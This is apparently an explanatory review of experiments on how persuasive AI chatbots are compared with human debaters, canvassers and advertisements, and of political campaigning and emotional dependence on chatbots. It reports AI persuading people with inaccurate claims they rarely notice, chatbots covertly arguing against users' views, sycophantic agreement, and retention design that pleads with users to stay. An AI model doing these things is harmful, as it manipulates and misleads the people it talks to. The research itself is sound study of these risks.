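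The four best persuaders in each of these three groups won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to AI's, so a debater who moved people half as far as AI did would earn an extra £7.50. The debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50 per conversation. They had a good reason to try, but they got no feedback during the experiment on how persuasive they had been.

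AI's lead over the debaters depends on which AI conversations they are compared with. The 4.6 pp in the table uses AI's average across all three experiments, but AI led by 6.0 pp in the debaters' own experiment. AI probably did somewhat worse in the canvassers' experiment, which would lower the average. If so, it led the canvassers by less than 5.9 pp within that experiment. The researchers also analyzed each experiment separately and found no meaningful differences between them.

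No individual debater in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as AI. The highest estimate among the 275 people was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. Because each debater held only about 18 conversations, the researchers pulled the individual estimates toward the group average to limit the effect of luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (the debaters who returned for a second experiment have two each) were significantly above AI's, which could easily be due to chance. Some people may still be more persuasive than AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians as groups that might do better.

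AI was more persuasive than people on all ten stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Its lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. Because the persuaders chose their own style, this is weaker evidence than if the researchers had assigned one.

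### Coaching the debaters

Board-game players have improved after exposure to programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to learn from the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

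The debaters then argued the same stances again for the same rewards. Their messages were about 19% longer this time, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation (about 4.6 instead of 3). Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, the highest of any human group, but the increase of about 1 pp could have been due to chance, and AI's effect was still 4.1 pp larger.

Coaching changed what the debaters wrote but barely changed how fast they wrote it. They averaged 54 words in 95 seconds before coaching (34 words a minute) and 59 words in 110 seconds afterwards (32 words a minute). The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second, which is faster than anyone can type.

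### Slowing the AI down

The amount of text a persuader produces in a given time is its throughput. To find out how much of AI's lead came from throughput, the researchers added a version of AI with roughly the debaters' message length and speed. They could impose the delay directly, but language models follow word limits only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore set a new target for each model every day:

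next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 at the halfway point. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 21 / 0.5 = 42 words. If the model averages 42 over the second half, its overall average will be 51. If it overshoots again, the next day's target will be even lower.

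The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message. This table compares it with the coached debaters and the unrestricted AI. The words-per-conversation figures are rough because they come from multiplying two averages.

| | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Factual claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | – |
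| Slowed AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 | about 4.6 | −4.1 pp |

The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about ±1.7), so any real difference is probably small.

This is also evidence against the idea that AI is more persuasive because it keeps people talking. The slowed AI's conversations had almost as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, but its effect was 4.2 percentage points smaller. Its conversations also ran 1.7 turns longer than the coached debaters' did, yet it was no more persuasive. The difference between the two versions of the AI was how much they told people in those turns.

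However, the restriction changed message length and delay together. A persuadee who waits a minute and a half for every reply may get bored, and persuadees did enjoy these conversations less. An experiment with short, instant messages and long, slow ones would show how much length and delay each contribute.

### Why more claims might persuade

An automated system extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked them against web searches. For example, "The bus lane opened in 2019, and the average journey is now four minutes shorter" contains two checkable claims, while "Everyone deserves a decent bus service" contains none. A conversation's claim density is the number of such claims it contains.

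In a linear fit across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The researchers put claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling, whether from 3 claims to 6 or from 18 to 36, should add about the same effect. The relationship was just as close among the human groups alone.

Ratings from the people being persuaded also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them. If the AI's lead had come mainly from warmth, slowing it should have lowered the ratings of feeling understood the most.

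Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways in which extra claims could make a message more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

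The number of claims can't fully explain the results, because the slowed AI made about 12 per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they tied. Either the debaters made more persuasive claims, perhaps by choosing them better or fitting them to the person, or the long waits made the slowed AI less persuasive. When the researchers compared people and AI at equal numbers of claims, with the slowed AI included, people were 1.4 percentage points more persuasive, a difference that chance could just about explain.

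Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. GPT-4 still won when it had personal facts, so a model can evidently out-persuade people without writing more than they do. Without those facts, GPT-4 and people tied, which fits the throughput explanation because GPT-4 had no advantage in length.

Liu and colleagues thought confident wording was a better explanation. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, but word count did not clearly account for its success. The best predictor was the use of "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", which Claude used at a higher rate than people did. But DeepSeek used even more of them and was less persuasive than Claude, so confident wording can't be the only factor. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was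 more persuasive than people even though it used fewer maximizers.

The difference may lie in the task. Someone undecided between two answers to a trivia question has little to judge by except how sure the persuader sounds. An opinion about policy usually has reasons behind it, so a persuader who can supply many new reasons has more ways to change it.

### False claims persuade too

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75), which is the opposite of what we would expect if people gave weight only to true claims. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 groups and persuaders who make many claims usually make many accurate ones too. But other results also support it: accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot.

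Persuadees were also very poor at telling when a persuader was unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with persuadees' suspicion that the persuader had lied or made things up, so it accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

Some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Worryingly, the less accurate models' errors barely reduced how persuasive they were. A company could release a persuasive model with a high error rate, and the people talking to it would hardly notice the errors.

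People do better when they can check a claim against something they already know. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. The decline came almost entirely from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently kept a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop when the persuader was human.

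Repeated exposure can teach people to distrust an unreliable AI, at least when its mistakes are obvious. But over ten questions, people whom Claude was trying to mislead still got only 55% right, compared with 70% for people who took the quiz alone. Claims about housing policy or prison sentences are also harder to check from memory than trivia, and most of the people the AI tried to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had nothing to check its claims against.

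### Asking for money

A fourth experiment tested persuasion with real donations, because moving a slider on a survey costs nothing. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation, and then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what an individual donation achieves.

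Compared with the neutral conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 21 pence. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pp. Claude persuaded more people to give something, with a lead of 6.0 pp, and those who gave donated 12.9 pp more.

The paper's summary describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, since 21.3 / 6.6 is 3.2. That ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pp. Dividing 21.3 by each end of that range gives ratios of 14.2 and 1.8. AI's lead of 14.7 pp, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, is the better figure to remember.

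The experiment gives less evidence about why Claude did better. The people being persuaded rated their partner on 14 statements about seven persuasion techniques, such as stirring emotion, asking for a small commitment first, and explaining what a donation does. Claude scored higher on all 14. It probably wasn't better at every technique, and the researchers suspect that people who felt convinced gave high marks on every statement.

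This is the study's strongest evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers. But the stakes were low, since people were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. Experienced in-person fundraisers rely on their faces, their voices and the slight awkwardness of saying no to someone in person, and a chat window removes all of these.

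### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 persuadees, roughly two-thirds of the original number, rated the same stances again. About ten months had passed for most of them, and about five for the rest.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
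| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | |

AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' was indistinguishable from zero. The difference in the share of each effect that remained is too uncertain to show that AI's effects last longer. But AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders'. This counts against the suspicion that AI's rapid messages simply overwhelm people, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

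A common doubt about persuasion studies is that participants report the change of mind they think the researchers want. Few people would still be doing that at the follow-up ten months later, so at least some of the change was real, although the researchers had not preregistered this part of the study.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, persuadees got another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving.

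So a single conversation with an AI or a human persuader has little lasting effect. Whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate is an open question, and it matters more for AI, which can talk to the same person every week at almost no cost.

### Winning a debate and changing a mind

The result was much closer in a contest with a different scoring rule. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, which are formal written contests for and against a motion. Five independent raters read each debate without knowing who had written which side, and each picked a winner. Llama won 51.2% of the 500 verdicts, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average performance score.

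Raters generally rated Llama higher than the people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They rated the two about the same on most questions of substance, such as how convincing each side was and how good its evidence was.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so some of the contrast with the later contest is due to a weaker model. The two contests also measure different things. Debate raters judge who argued better, which they can do without changing their minds. A woman who strongly supports a congestion charge might read a debate about it, vote for the charge's opponent as the better debater, and still support the charge. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would count her as persuaded only if her own rating of the charge changed.

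The lack of an opponent should also make a large volume of information much more useful in a one-to-one chat than in a debate. A debater who makes 30 claims faces a trained opponent who looks for the weak ones, and the rater reads the rebuttal. In a chat, the person being persuaded hears only one side, from a partner who knows far more about the topic, and has to find the weak claims alone.

Audience votes like the one at Project Debater's debut fall in between, because the winner is the side that gains more votes during the debate. Slonim and colleagues point out that this rule gives the side with less initial support more room to gain. Before the preschool debate, 79% of the audience favored subsidies and 13% opposed them. Project Debater, arguing in favor, could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. After the debate, 62% still favored subsidies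 and 30% opposed them, so Natarajan won even though most of the audience still disagreed with his side.

Belluzzo and colleagues' raters tended to move toward the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or Llama had argued it. Good arguments may have changed their minds, or the raters may have picked the side they were already moving toward. Either way, picking a debate's winner and being persuaded are connected, but a win rate can't be converted into percentage points of opinion change.

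A contest without a human audience provides even less evidence of persuasion. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a system that won 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people. The judge was Google's Gemini, and its explanations often included praise for the quality and density of the system's evidence. The result shows how one language model judges debates, but people may be persuaded by different things.

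### Is the speed limit fair?

AI tied with the best human persuaders when its typing speed was limited. This result can support the claim that AI beats the best human persuaders, or the opposing claim that it beats them only by typing faster. Which claim is closer to the truth depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting what will happen when a charity or a company puts AI in a chat window. Speed is part of what AI brings to the task, and an organization would have little reason to make its chatbot wait 92 seconds and stop at 55 words.

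The results under the speed limit are more informative about skill. With similar time and space, the models did no better than the debaters at choosing what to say. That is still remarkable for a general-purpose chatbot, since the debaters included some of the best in the world and had prepared for weeks. But it doesn't support the idea that AI has discovered a persuasion technique that people lack.

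The human persuaders had a handicap too. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had done 16 hours of research had to retype every statistic. In an ordinary text campaign, a person could paste in a prepared paragraph and adjust it in a few seconds. An experiment that let experts paste in their own prepared material would better test how much of the gap comes from typing speed.

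Debating aloud would close much of the gap in word count. At about 150 words a minute, a debater who took 95 seconds to type 54 words could have spoken roughly 240, close to AI's 294. But spoken claims are harder to reread and take in, AI systems can talk too, and no one has yet run this contest aloud. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so people would not necessarily win.

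### Strangers who are paid to read

The persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, but much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, as when a friend asks for a vote or a doctor recommends a vaccine. Someone who trusts the sender may need only one reason, or none, so the extra claims AI makes could matter less in those cases.

Payment may matter even more. If AI wins because it delivers more information, its advantage depends on people being willing to read it all. The persuadees earned about £12 an hour and had to stay for at least two turns, and the analysis excluded anyone who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. Under those conditions, people will read a 294-word message and then five more like it, but many people reading on a phone at a bus stop would stop after the second line.

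## How far the persuasion results carry into politics

A political campaign, unlike the researchers who ran those contests, has to win people's attention before it can persuade them. Its usual alternative to a chatbot is an advertisement, and it ultimately needs a signature, a donation or a vote.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

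Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 pp further than the message did for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp further for GPT-4.5. These are gains of 41% and 52%, so the messages alone must have moved people by about 7 pp and the conversations by about 10 pp. The effect of the message may matter more to a campaign, because a message fits in a leaflet or a social media post and nobody has to agree to a chat. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find that conversation or tailoring added much to a single generic message, though a gap of 3 pp would be easy to miss in a smaller experiment.

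The *Levers* study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive, including changes to post-training, the further training that developers give a model.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4o with newer post-training | 3.5 pp |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 pp |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 pp |
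| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| Information about the user | 0.4 pp |

For the second row, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without a large budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

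Personalization, the subject of much public worry, added very little. This fits the corrected result of Salvi and colleagues' debates.

The more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a Llama model to make up information produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that supplies 25 facts in one conversation runs out of good ones.

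A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the contests with human experts, 14% remained after five to ten months.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In early 2025, chatbots were about as persuasive as advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference between Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and videos that argued for the same policies.

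*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. It compared the share of people who supported a position afterwards with the share in a control group, so an effect of 20 pp means that 20 more people in every 100 supported the persuader's position. These figures aren't comparable with those from the *Levers* study, which measured how far the average person moved along a scale.

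| Persuader | In-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 pp | 14.1 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 pp | 11.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 pp | 5.9 pp (from an earlier study) |
| **Second experiment, November 2025** | | |
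| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 pp | 16.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 pp | 14.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 pp | 10.7 pp |

Claude came first in every comparison and Grok last in all but one. Models next to each other in the ranking are often too close to separate, but on the minimum wage in the second experiment, Claude's lead over Grok was well beyond what chance would explain. Figures were lower in the second experiment, probably because the chatbot always argued against what the person already thought. Grok 4 took part in both experiments and its figures fell too, so the drop doesn't mean that newer models are worse persuaders.

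The comparison with advertisements is more reliable for immigration than for the minimum wage. In the minimum wage test, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate of its effect from their 2025 study. They reweighted that estimate to match the new participants, which lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. This is a large correction for two samples that differed only slightly on the characteristics they measured. With the original estimate, AI's average lead on the minimum wage would be about 4 points instead of 8.

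The advertisements also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison is practical because campaigns would use each format this way, but some of AI's lead may come from having people's attention for longer. In the 2025 study, a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models have not been compared with a video of that length.

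One of the main findings of the *Levers* study did not hold across models. Chen and colleagues gave models the same prompt to supply facts and evidence, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a six-minute conversation moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than video advertisements usually do.

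### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did after the conversation. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

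The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organization behind the petition about 8 pence more of their bonus. In the second, the share who directed a donation to that organization instead of another charity rose by 6.1 percentage points.

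The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. For the measured correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, the range is still about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so there was little variation for opinion change to predict.

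The results for particular strategies are better evidence that what changes opinions may not get people to sign. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The best for getting signatures was a prompt that let the model mix all the other strategies, followed by one that had people plan when and how they would act. How much people said they had learned also correlated with opinion change (0.87 in the first experiment) but not with signing (−0.15).

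A likely reason is that the two effects happen in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who had. For example, a woman who has wanted nuclear disarmament for years but never signed anything might sign after seven minutes with a chatbot, simply because it asked her to. Her neighbor, who thought disarmament was naive, might hear reasons that make him more open to it but still not sign. A campaign that wants its own supporters to act can't learn much from experiments on changing minds, which make up most of the research.

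Signing takes little effort, though, and these participants were already at a screen and being paid. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get a similar share of people to go to a polling station.

### Persuasion that nobody agreed to

A chatbot's owner can also slip arguments into conversations people start for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

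Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 1,000 people, and an effect of 0.034 would be hard to tell from zero.

The simplest explanation is that the topic rarely came up. People who use a chatbot for recipes and cover letters can easily go two months without mentioning economic policy. If covert arguments were as effective as the open conversation for everyone who saw one, and nobody else's views changed, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of users (0.034 / 0.36) had seen one. If half of users had seen one, the covert arguments would have been only about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. The result could therefore mean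 that covert persuasion is weak, or that it is strong but users seldom encounter it.

It might also be weak because an aside in an answer to another question is shorter than a full argument, and the user may skip it. Some of the effect of an argument made in the second week would also have faded by the eighth.

Secrecy itself is unlikely to make an AI less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The AI was less persuasive when it couldn't use facts and counterarguments. A covert persuader might therefore lose most of its persuasive effect if it keeps its remarks vague to avoid notice.

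Language models may be less persuasive in politics when people are told beforehand that the models can be prompted to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before a conversation. It explained that developers or users can prompt a language model to persuade, and that the model may then present one side of an issue. The warning cut attitude change by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no significant difference.

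The difference in topics may explain why this seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*. Someone who hears a good argument about housing policy can reasonably suspect that the other side has equally good ones, and the warning gives them a reason to think so. There are fewer good arguments for a false claim about a secret plot.

A warning about motive also reduces persuasion more than a label saying that AI wrote the message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which labeling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most people believed the label.

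Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is right about open persuasion, but covert persuasion also reaches people who never agreed to it. If its effect of 1 percentage point is real, covert persuasion moves more users in total than the 21-point effect of open persuasion whenever fewer than about 5% of users (1 in 21) would accept an open argument.

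### From one conversation to an electorate

The same reasoning applies to any kind of campaigning. An experiment measures the effect on people who take part, while an election depends on the effect on everyone:

change in the population = reach × share who take part × effect × share that lasts

Reach is the share of voters who get the invitation, see the advertisement or use the chatbot. All the inputs in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

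| | Reach | Share who take part | Effect | Share that lasts | Voters moved, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign advertises its chatbot | 50% | 1% start a conversation | 15 pp | 40% | 300 |
| A campaign shows a short video | 50% | 80% watch it | 0.5 pp | 40% | 800 |
| A popular chatbot slips in arguments | 30% | 20% raise the topic | 5 pp | 40% | 1,200 |

In the first row, 500,000 of the million voters see the invitation and 5,000 of them start a conversation. The chatbot persuades 15% of those, or 750 people, and 300 still agree when they vote. The chatbot is 30 times as persuasive as the video but moves fewer than half as many voters, because so few people talk to it. If it were twice as persuasive, it would still move fewer voters than the video.

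The calculation also assumes that people who accept the invitation are as persuadable as participants in an experiment. If most are already supporters, their opinions will change less, although the petition experiments suggest that they would be good people to ask for a signature.

The first row draws on figures that Chen and colleagues measured. They ran advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw one, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, the chatbot raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 pp at first and about 5 pp after a month. Multiplying 0.9% by 5 pp gives an average lasting effect of about 0.04 pp per person shown the advertisement. They estimate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 lasting changes of mind.

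Better models have since raised the effect, but that does nothing for the 0.9%.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and advertisements $100. The comparison depends heavily on how much of each survey effect they assumed would survive in the real world. They assumed that all of the chatbots' effect would. For advertisements, they asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would survive and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7, making them much cheaper than chatbots. The researchers point out both assumptions.

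Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could buy it. That is good evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones. A shift of 300 voters per million is 0.03 percentage points, which no opinion poll could detect. Simon (2026) thinks in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the hard part, and the Meta test supports this.

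### Who agrees to talk

People might refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot because it is a machine, or because they don't want to talk to any campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue they cared about, then described a campaign on the other side that wanted to discuss it. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign used a human or an AI chatbot, and in whether it wanted to inform people or persuade them.

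Using AI did not significantly change how willing people said they were to take part. Average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. The invitation was imaginary, and people who said they were willing might still ignore a real one. In the Meta test, almost 99% of those who saw the advertisement never wrote to the chatbot. The groups and invitations were different, but stated willingness is a poor number to put into the formula.

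Britons were slightly less willing to talk to the chatbot, by 0.23 points, when its stated aim was to persuade them. The drop among Americans was similar but could be due to chance. Britons who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, which fits the finding that many people choose AI listeners because they expect less judgment.

People did find AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain on the same 7-point scales. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by about half a point, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. So a chatbot may get as many conversations as a human canvasser the first time but fewer later on. A campaign that wins over 300 voters could also annoy many of the 495,000 who saw the invitation and ignored it, and the formula doesn't account for that.

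### When the voter starts the conversation

Campaigns can try to influence the answers voters get when they consult chatbots on their own, without having to invite them to a conversation. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that one in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race. The firm Visigent proposed that a Republican candidate publish hundreds of policy pages for chatbots to draw on and regularly check what the chatbots said about him. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them.

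If that is true, the second factor in the formula stops being a problem, because the voter has already asked the chatbot. The effect per conversation is unknown. It may be small, because a chatbot that repeats a candidate's policy page isn't trying to persuade anyone and may draw on the opponent's page as well. But someone who looks up a candidate for the state legislature may have no opinion to overcome and may not look anywhere else, which could make the effect larger.

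## Patience, continued use and turning away from people

Repeated use raises the concern that people might gradually come to confide in AI instead of each other. Someone who confides in a chatbot after a bad day can do so again the next night, while someone who asks about a candidate may never raise the subject again. The concern about repeated use is separate from AI's persuasive lead, which doesn't seem to come from keeping people talking.

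Patience-driven engagement means continuing to use an AI because it is always available, never gets tired or judgmental, and requires nothing in return. A chatbot isn't patient in the human sense, because it has no other demands on its time, but users never have to worry about waking it, boring it or owing it a favor.

### How patience could change habits

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that most people don't set out to get emotional support from AI. They ask for help with a tense email, mention how angry they are with the colleague it is for, and get a kind reply. The reply is better than they expected, so they are more likely to bring up something personal next time.

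Suppose Ines has argued with her brother and is deciding whom to talk to. She rates each possible conversation from 0 to 10 on how much good she expects from it and how much trouble it would be, then weighs the two against each other.

| Option | Expected benefit | Trouble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a friend | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A chatbot she has never confided in | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The same chatbot after one good conversation | 6 | 1 | 5 |

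At first she calls the friend. One night the friend is asleep, so she tries the chatbot, and it goes well. The next time, the chatbot is the better option, although nothing about the friend has changed. If she now calls the friend less often, each call may feel more awkward, which raises the trouble of calling to 6 and makes the friend an even worse option. Researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices change which later choices look attractive.

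The argument can fail at several points. The chatbot's appeal may wear off. Ines may use it only on nights when she would otherwise have talked to nobody, in which case the friend loses nothing. The table also leaves out much of what a friend offers, such as coming over with dinner, and it lists being needed in return as trouble, though many people value it.

### Patience, flattery and retention

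People may also return to a chatbot because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Or they may return because the app is designed to retain them, for example by responding to a goodbye with a plea to stay. Ines might be back for a fourth night because the chatbot was available at 1 a.m., because it told her that her brother was wrong, or because it made leaving awkward.

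Trials can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others constant. To test flattery, researchers can give everyone an equally available chatbot and vary how much it agrees with them. To test retention design, they can vary only how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. Testing the effect of patience would require a less patient chatbot, perhaps one that is unavailable overnight or allows only three conversations a week. Researchers have run good trials of flattery and retention design, but the evidence for an effect of patience is still mostly indirect.

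Which outcome a study measures also matters. A person can enjoy a chatbot, or say they would use it again, but not return to it once they are no longer paid to take part. They can also enjoy it and still see their friends as much as before.

### A month of daily conversations

The main evidence for path dependence over weeks comes from a 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology) or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

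| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

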